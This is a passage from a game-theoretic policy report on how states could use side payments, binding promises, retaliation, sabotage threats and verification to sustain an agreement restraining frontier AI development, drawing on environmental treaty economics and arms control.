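Payment can also work when the two governments do not fear a loss of control equally. If the leader's C is 2, it can pay up to 0.223, which is enough to keep a follower with a C as low as 0.40 in the deal. A follower's lack of concern about the danger is therefore not by itself a reason to give up on payment. But a follower then has a reason to seem less worried than it is, because the leader will pay more to keep it in the deal. When each side has a C of 2, any payment from 0.073 to 0.223 would satisfy both, and a follower that can convince the leader it is less worried will get a larger payment within that range.

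A payment is often worth more or less to the follower than it costs the leader, though the calculation so far has treated the two as equal. At a C of 1, the follower needs 0.167 and the leader can spend only 0.084, but the deal would still work if the leader could offer something that cost it no more than half of what it was worth to the follower. Money that a government has to extract from a hostile legislature may instead cost the leader more than it is worth to the follower.

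The leader could instead let the follower catch up. At a C of 2, the follower's temptation disappears once the lead shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.03. The leader's chance of winning after joint restraint would then fall from 0.73 to 0.58, a loss of 0.15, about twice the minimum side payment. On these numbers, a leader should prefer to pay the follower to stay behind, though a follower that cares about its rank for other reasons may refuse.

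### Why both states may still race after a payment

Suppose C is 2 and the leader agrees to pay 0.15, about the middle of the feasible range, whenever both states restrain. The payoffs are then as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower restrains | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| **Leader races** | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

With the payment, each state does best by matching the other. Joint restraint is now stable, which it was not before, but so is joint racing, because the leader pays nothing during a race and each state's exposure is still about 0.13. The payment has turned the problem into an assurance game, and the follower will still want evidence that the leader is holding back. The payment also gives the follower more to gain from trusting the leader, but it cuts the leader's margin in favour of restraint from 0.22 to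 0.07, so the leader has to be surer of the follower than before.

The leader could rule out the race by promising to pay the follower at least 0.130 for restraint, even if the leader itself raced. The follower would then restrain whatever the leader did. Knowing this, the leader would restrain too, because restraint would leave it with 0.60 and racing with 0.38. This would cost the leader only 0.057 more than the minimum payment, but the follower would have to believe that the leader would keep paying a state it was trying to beat.

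### The same problem in environmental treaties

Economists arrived at the joint-surplus condition by studying pollution, where each country gains if others cut their emissions but would rather not cut its own. *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco 1997) reviews this work and distinguishes profitable treaties from stable ones. A treaty is profitable if every member does better than it would with no treaty. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the notation used here, a treaty is profitable only if R is at least P, and it keeps its members only if R is at least T. Many treaties are profitable without being stable, and the stable ones in these models usually have few members.

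Transfers can sometimes close the gap. A treaty is potentially internally stable if its members' total payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving alone while the rest stayed. With two states, this is the joint-surplus condition. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) proposed giving each member what it could get by leaving, then dividing what remains among the members. Of all the coalitions that transfers could hold together, this method stabilises the one that does the most good worldwide.

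In the running example at a C of 2, the leader would first receive 0.508 and the follower 0.342, leaving 0.149 to share. If they split this equally, the leader pays the follower 0.148. The rule has some appeal as a starting point for negotiations because it sets what each side must have before anyone argues about fairness. But it also rewards a state for being able to do well by cheating, which the other side may resent.

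Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012) recommend rules of this kind especially where outsiders benefit from other countries' cooperation. This applies to restraint on frontier AI, because a state outside the agreement would face less danger from its rivals and have a better chance of beating them. Each additional state able to build frontier AI has its own gain from leaving, and the members have to cover all of these gains. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain, though their model has only two.

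Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that a coalition's members could use transfers financed from its gains to bring in more countries, and even every country, but only with some form of commitment. When countries are alike, a member that pays others to join may do better by leaving and letting the remaining members pay. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, assumed that one group of countries could commit to cooperation and asked when that group could pay a less concerned group to join.

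The commitment matters less if countries differ, as Carraro and Siniscalco noted in their later review. In *International Cooperation for Sale*, Barrett (2001) argued that side payments can raise participation when countries are strongly asymmetric, and the usual example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Asymmetry helps in the running example because the leader prefers joint restraint to racing alone, so it will keep to a payment of up to 0.223 without any outside guarantee. If the payment is larger, something else has to hold the leader to the deal.

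Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, solved the treaty game once for countries with different costs of cutting pollution and once for countries that suffer different damage from it. The nearest parallels here are differences in capability and in C. Either difference can make a payment possible, so two equally capable states can still strike a deal if one fears a loss of control much more than the other does.

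The treaty models also show that the payment needed depends heavily on what happens after a breach. Carraro and Siniscalco assume that the other members carry on when one leaves. Some economists assume instead that the whole treaty collapses, in which case any profitable treaty keeps its members. If a frontier AI treaty would collapse after a breach, the follower would compare R with P instead of T. At a C of 2, it would be choosing between 0.269 and −0.071, and would need no payment. Which comparison is right depends on whether the leader would notice a breach and could respond before the follower had gained much from it. The follower therefore needs the payment of 0.073 when the leader cannot respond in time.

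### What it costs to make a follower forgo frontier AI

Under joint restraint, the follower keeps a chance of winning later. If the leader wants the follower to forgo frontier AI altogether, it must also compensate the follower for losing that chance.

Suppose that the follower gives up all chance of winning and that the leader, with no rival to hurry it, is then certain to win safely. Roussel and colleagues do not make the second assumption. The follower gets 0 if it complies. If it races against the unhurried leader, it gets T, which is 0.342 when C is 2. It therefore needs a payment of about 0.34, with 0.27 to replace its chance of winning under joint restraint and 0.07 to cover its temptation. At the imaginary $10 trillion, the payment rises from about $730 billion to $3.4 trillion.

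Greater fear of losing control lowers this price and the price of joint restraint by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.27. When C is 2.79, the follower would join a mutual pause without payment but would still want a payment of 0.27 to forgo frontier AI.

In principle, the leader can afford to pay the follower 0.342 to give up its programme. After paying this out of a certain win, the leader keeps 0.658, the same as if it paid the minimum of 0.073 for joint restraint. In the model, the leader therefore has no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other. In practice, mutual restraint requires far smaller transfers, and under the other arrangement the leader would have to pay after winning, when it has least reason to do so. A follower that dismantled its programme first could no longer gain 0.342 by racing, and would have to accept less if the leader reopened the terms.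 The follower therefore has good reason to ask for much of the payment in advance.

The case is worse if the leader keeps racing. The follower then gives up its 23% chance of winning safely without becoming any safer, so it needs a payment of 0.229 at every value of C. The leader gains exactly that much when the follower leaves, so no payment can make both of them better off.

This result assumes that both sides value the prize and the payment equally, so a leader might still strike a deal if it can offer something its competitors value more than it does. But the result undermines the common idea that a leader could buy out its competitors and continue at full speed. Buying them out creates a surplus if the leader then slows down to make its systems safe. Slowing down also raises the required payment from 0.229 to 0.342, because a careful leader is easier to overtake.

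### Promises that bind even a state that races

The joint-surplus condition applies to payments that end as soon as either side races. Two rivals can avoid it if each makes a binding promise to reward the other's restraint, regardless of what it does itself. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a family of such schemes, called compensation mechanisms. In the version for the prisoner's dilemma, the players first announce how much each will pay the other for cooperating, then choose whether to cooperate.

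Take the symmetric prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, treated as amounts, and let each state promise the other 1.5.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by restraining, whatever the other does. If both restrain, the two payments cancel out. The promises work because a state that races alone forfeits the 1.5 it would have received and still owes the other 1.5. Each promise has to cover only the other state's temptation. If the aim is to rule out a race altogether, it has to cover the larger of that state's temptation and exposure.

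Binding promises can help even when C is 0, the least promising part of the running example. Both states are then tempted to race, the leader by 0.054 and the follower by 0.260, and ordinary payments fail by a wide margin. Suppose the leader promises to pay the follower 0.27 for restraining, and the follower promises to pay the leader 0.19 for doing the same. The follower then restrains whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is to restrain too. The leader pays a net 0.08 and ends with 0.65, compared with 0.62 in a race. The follower ends with 0.35, compared with 0.23 in a race.

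Charness, Fréchette and Qin tested the idea in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2005), with groups of 16 people who played 25 rounds of one of three prisoner's dilemmas. Depending on the game, players cooperated 43% to 68% of the time when they could make binding promises, compared with 11% to 18% when they could not. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, cooperation rose from 26% to 50%.

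Promises helped a great deal, but a large share of choices were still uncooperative. Charness and colleagues had deliberately picked games in which the theoretically suitable promises also left mutual defection as an equilibrium. In one game, promises of 12 and 16 gave the players 44 and 48 if both cooperated, but a player who expected the other to defect still did better by defecting. A sophisticated enough player could rule out mutual defection by reasoning about which offers the other might have made instead, but Charness and colleagues doubted that people in an experiment would reason that way, and there is little reason to expect cabinets to do so.

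Players were most likely to cooperate when the two promises were equal, and promises that brought their final payoffs closer together worked better than promises that drove them apart. In the running example, a payment from leader to follower narrows the payoff gap, which is mildly encouraging. But the experiment involved small sums and the laboratory enforced the promises, so it is better evidence of how people respond to secure promises than of whether states could make them.

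Payments may fail to secure cooperation even when enforcement is perfect. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, working paper 2000, final version 2005) assumes that all promises bind, contracting costs nothing and everyone knows the payoffs. Players can promise payments for any combination of actions. In one prisoner's dilemma, R is 2, T is 4, P is 0 and S is −1. If each player promises 2 for the other's cooperation, joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But a player who expects the other to promise 2 can do better by instead promising slightly more than 1 for every act of cooperation by either player, including its own.

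A player that promises to pay if it cooperates offsets part of its own reward for cooperating, which makes its defection credible. The other player still cooperates because the payment slightly more than covers its exposure of 1. The player that made the offer ends with nearly 3 instead of 2. In the terms used here, it has paid its rival to forgo so that it can race alone. Each player could make such an offer and expect about 3 from it, but joint cooperation produces only 4 in total, so the cooperative promises break down.

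Jackson and Wilkie also give a prisoner's dilemma in which the promises hold, with an R of 3, a T of 4, a P of 1 and an S of 0. In their failed case, temptation is larger than exposure (2 against 1). Here the two are equal, so a player that buys its rival's restraint and races alone gets no more than it would from joint cooperation. In the running example with a C of 2, the leader has even less reason to race alone. It would keep 0.38 if it paid for the follower's exposure and raced alone, and 0.66 if it paid the minimum for joint restraint. Shared danger removes most of the profit from paying a rival to hold back and then racing alone, but a leader that thought AI was safe might well try it.

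The result depends on how the parties bargain. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later study of the same problem, certain efficient outcomes survive more often if the two players take turns making offers. Jackson and Wilkie themselves suggest that the parties could sign a contract forbidding further contracts between them. An AI agreement could include a similar clause to stop either state from later using private offers to change what the other had accepted.

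They also found that a neutral third party makes cooperation much easier to support. With only two players, A can promise to pay B a large sum if A defects, but B can cancel that penalty by promising to return the money. If A promises the same sum to both B and a third party, B would have to pay A twice what it received to cancel the penalty. The third party needs no stake in the game and can simply hold a deposit. Charness and colleagues point out that property buyers and construction firms already use deposits and performance bonds this way.

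A state could similarly deposit assets with a neutral holder and forfeit them if it raced. At a C of 2, a deposit worth 0.073 would be enough for a follower that trusted the leader to restrain itself. Unlike a side payment, the deposit would cost nobody anything as long as the agreement held. But Jackson and Wilkie's model assumes a court that can see what each player has done and make it pay. Two states with secret AI programmes would have to create that court, and it would need to stop a government that might just have won the race from taking back its deposit.

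## Enforcement when payment is not enough

Without a court to hold deposits and collect on promises, states have to punish breaches themselves. The simplest punishment is to start racing again. Two rivals can threaten this without a third party or a budget, and the threat can restrain a state when no affordable payment would. But the threat works only if the injured state can still punish a breach after it happens, and a state that has just lost a race to superintelligence might not be able to.

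### How a later round restrains a tempted state

Suppose two states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each threatens to race forever once it sees the other race, a strategy called a grim trigger. Each state values the next period at δ times the present one, and this discount factor is below 1 because governments are impatient and there may be no next period. Suppose also that a breach goes unanswered for L periods, because the other state hasn't noticed it or needs time to respond.

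A state that keeps restraining gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks the agreement gets T for L periods and P ever after, worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + δ^L × P]/(1 − δ)

Restraint is worth at least as much as a breach if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Fearon derived the same condition for states that can act at any moment. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the rival must respond to a breach within six periods. A less patient state, with a δ of 0.8, would have to expect a response within three.

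A grim trigger is dangerous in a treaty because one false alarm would end restraint for good. Temporary punishments can also work, but they must last much longer when the rival is slow to respond. With the same numbers, two periods of racing are enough to deter a breach if the rival responds after one period, but eight are needed if it responds after four, and twenty-one if it responds after six.

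Payments also change these limits. Suppose A pays B 1 in every period until it notices a breach. B keeps collecting while its cheating goes unnoticed, so the payment raises B's T as well as its R. A now has eight periods to catch B instead of six. But B must catch A within three, because A gets less from the agreement and has more reason to leave it. Fearon argued more generally that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, though less so when the state with the worse terms would suffer badly without any agreement.

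### When a repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game

Repetition also connects the two games this report began with. Suppose each state chooses a plan for the whole series, either to restrain until the other races and then retaliate forever, or to always race. The table gives a state's total payoffs, using the numbers above and S = 0.

| Breach answered after | Both plan to retaliate (R) | It always races, the other retaliates (T) | Both always race (P) | It retaliates, the other always races (S) |
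|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 periods | 30 | 28.7 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 7 periods | 30 | 30.9 | 10 | 4.8 |

In the first two rows, R is the highest payoff and the states are in an assurance game, even though each period on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, the slower response puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who wrote *The Stag Hunt*, used the same two plans to show that the threat of retaliation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

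States therefore still need reassurance even when enforcement succeeds, because a state that expects its rival to race in every period does better by racing from the start. A state that mistakenly trusts such a rival loses only 1 in total if responses are quick, since it soon finds out, but 4.7 if responses take six periods.

Real governments have many more than two plans. The online essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that repeated play has several good equilibria, which favour different players. If two players each insist on their own terms and retaliate forever when they don't get them, they can end up in a permanent race that neither wanted.

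### If the first breach is also the last

The threat of retaliation can enforce an agreement only if the wronged state will still be able to act after a violation. A breakout is a state's open or secret rush to acquire the capability it agreed to forgo. If a single breakout gives lasting dominance, the other state may discover it too late to respond. Fearon noticed the same problem in civil wars. A faction that seizes power can destroy or permanently weaken its opponents, so they cannot rely on the threat of retaliation to protect a power-sharing deal.

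The formula can include this danger. Let k be the chance that a breach brings lasting dominance before the rival responds, and suppose that dominance pays T in every later period. Restraint then requires

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − k)(T − P)]

With the numbers above, k cannot exceed 44% even if the rival responds after one period. Once k reaches 50%, no degree of patience is enough. If dominance is worth more than T, as its advocates expect, a patient state may be more tempted than an impatient one, because it puts more weight on the years of dominance that follow. This may partly explain why Root found that repeated play made rivalry over AGI worse.

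The running example is the extreme case, with one contest and one winner. Enforcement can still work there if the leader responds before the contest is over. Suppose the leader notices the follower's breach in time with probability d. If it does, it races too, and the follower gets P instead of T. The follower will restrain itself if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as before.

| C | Chance of a timely response needed to deter the follower | Can the leader pay the follower instead? |
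|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | No |
| 0.5 | 65% | No |
| 1 | 47% | No |
| 2 | 18% | Yes |

Enforcement therefore works in some cases where payment between the two states fails, though when C is 0 the leader must also expect at least a 33% chance that the follower would respond if the leader broke the agreement. An 18% chance of a timely response looks attainable, but an 87% chance looks very hard to attain against a government that is trying to hide its work.

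The leader must also be willing to race. A leader whose C is above 4.31 prefers to restrain even while the follower races, and a follower that knows this will not take the threat seriously. A government that is very afraid of losing control of AI therefore has trouble deterring one that isn't, unless it has another way to punish it.

### Sabotage before the breakout is complete

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a punishment in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a great power to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, fearing that the rival will either succeed or lose control of the AI. If every power expects this, none can hope to complete a bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already exists.

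Hendrycks and colleagues describe methods that range from spying to war. Insiders or hackers could tamper with training data, model weights or chips so that the finished system performs poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike the building itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think that moving underground would not protect a project. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and raise costs to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach them.

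Sabotage has two advantages over a threat to race. A leader that fears losing control can use it without running that risk, and it removes the follower's hope of winning. If the follower gets 0 when the leader disables its project, the chance of a timely response needed to deter the follower at a C of 0 falls from 87% to 49%. At a C of 2, the required chance rises slightly, from 18% to 21%, because a follower that fearful would rather lose safely than join a race.

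Sabotage also matters to a follower that agrees to forgo frontier AI. Once it has dismantled its programme, it can no longer threaten to race if the leader stops paying, but it may still be able to damage the leader's data centres. The follower would be unwise to give up that ability for little in return.

The proposal's main weakness is that governments under pressure would have to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial project, and do so early. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections to help with this, along with an understood ladder of escalation, data centres far from cities and promises not to fortify them. They say the system does not require lengthy treaty negotiations, but these measures would require governments to agree on a lot.

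Secret sabotage is also an unreliable deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. A government won't be deterred by an attack it doesn't recognize, and it may mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a state that has kept its word.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some place for carefully designed deterrence but warn that it becomes unstable if projects grow resistant to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI development may one day need fewer computers and less centralisation, which would make projects harder to find and disable. They also do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Sabotage is the most direct answer to the one-shot problem, but it seems better suited to protecting an agreement for a few years than to replacing one.

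### Withheld goods and lower limits

A state could withhold chips from a government that broke an agreement to forgo frontier AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want chip controls mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, but an exporter could also use them to enforce such an agreement. Cutting off chips would both punish the violator and slow its breakout, provided it still needed more chips. A government that had already stockpiled enough for its last training run could ignore the threat.

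Trade sanctions do not depend on what the cheat still needs for its AI programme. If sanctions lower P from 1 to −1 in the repeated example, the other state has ten periods to respond instead of six. But sanctions take time to hurt, and a government that expects to dominate the world within a year may also expect its rivals to lift them.

States could instead set the limit far below the level they fear. A state that broke it would then gain a somewhat better system rather than a decisive one, and the other side could respond before the violator got much further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that states that lose a race for less than decisive AI may catch up later, so there would be later chances to punish a breach.

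A low limit makes all parties give up useful AI that would have been safe. If this reduces R from 3 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the time allowed for a response falls from six periods to four. The designer should lower the limit only far enough that a breakout would take longer than the response, because any further reduction would increase the temptation to break out without making retaliation more effective.

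### Whether good compliance makes enforcement unnecessary

Some scholars of international law think threats do little to sustain treaties. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) attributed breaches mostly to vague treaty language, governments' limited capacity to keep their promises, and social or economic changes. They held that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. They also argued that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, so "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it pays" are rival starting points for research rather than testable hypotheses. In related work they favoured better dispute settlement procedures, technical and financial help, and openness about each party's conduct.

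In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the claim of what they called the managerial school, that states generally comply with treaties without much enforcement, but thought this happens because states choose easy treaties. They compared judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before if it also switches to simpler music.

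They argue that the key factor is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of a tariff treaty, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cuts get deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a cut of 5%, but even endless retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The cheating state must also lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, however much harm the other party suffered, so a penalty that only matches that harm may be too small.

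Their evidence from arms control fits this reasoning. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, SALT II, required real reductions in launchers and bombers but let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40%. The more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had serious violations. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Vague wording explains some disputes over that treaty but can hardly explain the oversized ships.

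The later treaties on nuclear and conventional forces in Europe, which required deep cuts without provisions for punishment, are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. They reply that the cuts reflected the transformation of the Soviet system, so the treaties may have changed less than they seemed to. This is plausible, but their argument depends heavily on guesses about what states would have done without a treaty. Under different guesses, the same record would support the managerial school much better.

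For frontier AI, Downs and colleagues have the stronger case. A limit that stopped a government from building what it considers the most important technology of the century would be very deep. If one successful breach could decide the contest, the "acceptable" level of compliance would also have to be close to perfect. Openness alone would not be enough, because a state tempted to cheat fears discovery only because of how the other side would respond.

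The managerial school's remedies are still useful when a breach is not deliberate. Officials may disagree in good faith about which training runs a treaty covers, and a government may fail to control its own companies. Punishing such cases as cheating could destroy an agreement that everyone wanted to keep. If all the parties prefer R to T, these errors may even be the main cause of breaches. The managerial account therefore fits assurance games better than prisoner's dilemmas, and states may have a good record of compliance partly because they often sign treaties they have little wish to break.

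### How patience delays agreement

In Fearon's model, the patience that makes retaliation effective can also make an agreement harder to reach. Two states choose between two deals, either of which they would both prefer to no deal, and each holds out for the one that favours it. A patient state gains more from getting its preferred deal, because it will enjoy the better terms for longer, and it minds the delay less.

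In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait for a deal is one year. If leaders discounted the future by only 5% a year, his formula would give an average wait of two years. The model allows only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory has no clear answer when states can compromise between them.

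He finds some support in the early Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Even after satellites made it possible to monitor missile limits, the two sides argued at length over which missiles to count and how many each could keep. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista thought that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a government has that preference or is holding out for better terms.

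A leader in frontier AI might reason as Dulles did and wait for better terms while its lead grows. A follower may prefer an open-ended ban to a two-year pause, but both sides would have more reason to hold out for better terms because the ban would fix them for longer. If both expect superintelligence soon, they have less reason to haggle, but the threat of retaliation also deters them less.

Fearon adds that states do not bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable. A government that refuses to discuss limits on frontier AI may therefore want those limits but see no way to stop others from cheating. Offering it money would not address that problem, but a credible plan for detecting and responding to breaches might persuade it to negotiate.

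Only the typology's comparison between T, a state's payoff from breaking the agreement while others comply, and R, its payoff when everyone complies, remains useful. It has to be applied to a particular draft, with its monitoring and penalties included. If the draft creates a prisoner's dilemma, some state is tempted to break it, and a payment, a heavier penalty or a faster response might remove the temptation. If a breach would probably succeed before anyone could respond, the threat of retaliation cannot remove the temptation, and the agreement has to depend on states that would not want to break it.

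## Reassurance and verification when restraint is already preferred

Even a state that would not want to break an agreement may race if it doubts that its rival will comply. Depending on its payoffs, a state may need only fairly weak evidence of compliance to hold back, or it may need to be almost certain.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. It expects qR + (1 − q)S from restraining and qT + (1 − q)P from racing, so it prefers to restrain if

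q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

The left side is what the state expects to gain by matching a rival that restrains. The right side is what it expects to lose by trusting a rival that races. Solving for q gives the confidence threshold:

q* = (P − S)/(R − T + P − S)

A state with no exposure has a threshold of zero, so it restrains itself whatever it expects the other side to do. If R equals T, the threshold is 100%, and if T is greater than R, no amount of confidence is enough.

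The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use to illustrate their trust dilemma (10, 2, 1 and 0) give a threshold of 1/9, or 11%. A state with these payoffs would restrain even if it thought its rival would probably race, which supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still permit cooperation. However, their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first, and game theorists usually put the row player's first. Under the usual convention, a state would get 2 for restraining alone and 0 for racing alone, so both states would restrain without any reassurance.

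Katzke and Futerman also say that the threshold falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing, R − P, widens, but that gap does not appear in the formula. The running example shows why this matters. The next table sets C to 3, which puts both states in an assurance game. All the figures for the running example in this section are newly calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

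| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.370 | 0.249 |
| Both race (P) | 0.171 | −0.221 |
| It restrains alone (S) | 0.097 | −0.340 |
| Margin for restraint (R − T) | 0.361 | 0.020 |
| Exposure (P − S) | 0.074 | 0.119 |
| Confidence threshold (q*) | 17% | 86% |

Both states would lose heavily if they raced, the leader by 0.56 and the follower by 0.49. But to choose restraint, the leader needs only 17% confidence that the follower will do the same, while the follower needs 86% confidence in the leader. The follower gets only 0.02 more from joint restraint than from racing alone, so even modest doubt about the leader outweighs the difference.

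The follower's threshold falls as it becomes more afraid of losing control, but it stays well above the leader's.

| C | Leader's threshold | Follower's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 20% | 99% |
| 3 | 17% | 86% |
| 3.5 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 3% | 49% |
| 4.3 | Under 1% | 42% |

If the two states were equally capable, each would need 48% confidence at a C of 3. Weak verification is therefore enough for the leader in this example but not for the follower. Officials in the leader's government who judge by how much proof would satisfy themselves are likely to underestimate how much they must give the follower.

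Katzke and Futerman suggest that states might need only to show each other that they are rational, because neither would then have a reason to defect. But a rational state would still race if it expected its rival to. Each state would also have to know the other's payoffs, and few foreign intelligence services could distinguish a follower whose C is 2.5, and who is therefore tempted to race, from one whose C is 3, who is not.

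### Payments and insurance that lower the threshold

A payment can lower the threshold of a state that already prefers joint restraint, but the effect depends on when the payer owes the money. The table compares three promises of 0.05 to the follower at C = 3. The third column shows how the leader's own threshold changes if the leader pays.

| Promise to the follower | Follower's threshold | Leader's threshold | Cost if both restrain |
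|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 17% | 0 |
| 0.05 for restraint, whatever the leader does | 50% | 17% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 for restraint, only if the leader restrains too | 63% | 19% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 for restraint, only if the leader races | 77% | 15% | 0 |

The sure payment in the second row helps the follower most because it raises both R and S. Each additional 0.01 of payment lowers the threshold by about seven points. The promise in the last row is insurance that raises only S. It does not change the follower's small margin for restraint, so the threshold stays high.

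An insurer can make up the difference by promising more. To bring the follower's threshold down to 50%, it would have to promise 0.099, exactly twice the sure payment that has the same effect. But the insurer owes nothing as long as the agreement holds. If the insurer is the leader, it also controls whether it ever has to pay, and the promise gives it another reason not to race. The payment for joint restraint gives the leader a reason to race, because it saves money by breaking the agreement.

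Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. This is a fair objection to a promise that removes all doubt, because the insurer would have to cover the follower's whole exposure of 0.119, or about $1.2 trillion if the prize is again put at $10 trillion. The objection has less force against a promise that only lowers the threshold, since even part of that sum would lower it somewhat.

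Insurance can also protect a state that signs an agreement other states then refuse to join. In economics, an assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, to finance public goods. If too few people sign, the organiser releases those who did and pays them a bonus. When the contract needs everyone's signature, this makes signing the better choice whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the contract takes effect and the organiser pays no bonuses.

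A treaty that enters into force only after every named state has ratified it resembles an ordinary assurance contract. When C is 3, a follower that ratifies gets 0.269 if the leader ratifies and complies. If the leader refuses to ratify, the treaty never binds the follower, which keeps racing and gets −0.221 instead of the −0.340 it would get by restraining alone. Ratifying therefore leaves the follower no worse off, and a sponsor could make it strictly better than waiting by offering a small bonus, payable only if the treaty failed to enter into force.

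Such clauses have two drawbacks. First, every named state gets a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. Second, the protection ends when the treaty enters into force. From then on, a follower that complies can end up restraining alone if the leader races in secret, so its threshold returns to 86%. A tempted state would also be happy to ratify, since it could then race against rivals that had stopped, so ratification is weak evidence of what a government intends. Insurance against a secret race would still protect the follower at that stage, but the follower could collect only if someone could show that the race had taken place.

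### Why states may settle on the worse outcome

States in an assurance game may fail to reach joint restraint even though both prefer it. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two reasons to expect a particular equilibrium. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it is better for everyone, as joint restraint is here, and risk dominant if it is the safer bet for players who are unsure of each other. When the two states are identical, racing is risk dominant if the threshold is above 50%, because a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint will then race.

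When the states differ, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion compares what each would lose by departing from each equilibrium. Racing is risk dominant if the product of the two states' exposures is larger than the product of their margins for restraint or, equivalently, if their confidence thresholds add up to more than 100%.

At a C of 3, the thresholds add up to 103%, so racing is narrowly risk-dominant even though it leaves each state worse off by about half the value of winning. If a third party insured the follower for 0.05, the sum would fall to 94%, and a sure payment of the same size would lower it to 67%. The free promise of insurance is therefore enough to make restraint risk-dominant. It looks more useful here than when judged by the follower's threshold alone, because the leader needs so little confidence.

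Experiments only partly support risk dominance. In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. Both players always had the same payoffs, and hunting the stag corresponds to restraint. Players did not reliably choose the stag, although both would have gained from doing so. They chose it more often when it was risk dominant, but behaviour still varied widely. In their 2020 working paper, Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient.

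The size of the stag's basin of attraction explained part of the remaining variation. The basin is the range of beliefs about the other player for which the stag is the better choice, so its size is 100% minus the threshold q*. A designer therefore has some reason to care how high the threshold is, as well as whether it crosses 50%. A payment that cuts it from 86% to 77% might still change what some governments do. But the players were not governments, and each knew that the other faced the same payoffs.

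### Promises, talk and costly signals

The simplest way for a state to reassure its rival is to announce that it will restrain. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such an announcement may convey nothing, even in an assurance game. A state that plans to race still does better if its rival restrains, provided that T is greater than P, so it will promise restraint, just as a state that means to restrain would. When C is 3, a leader that has decided to race gets 0.370 if the follower believes its promise and 0.171 if the follower does not.

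Aumann's argument is strongest if a government decides what to do before it speaks. A government that speaks first and decides afterwards has a reason to keep its word, because it expects that the other side believed it and will show restraint, in which case it prefers to do the same. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government decided before or after it spoke.

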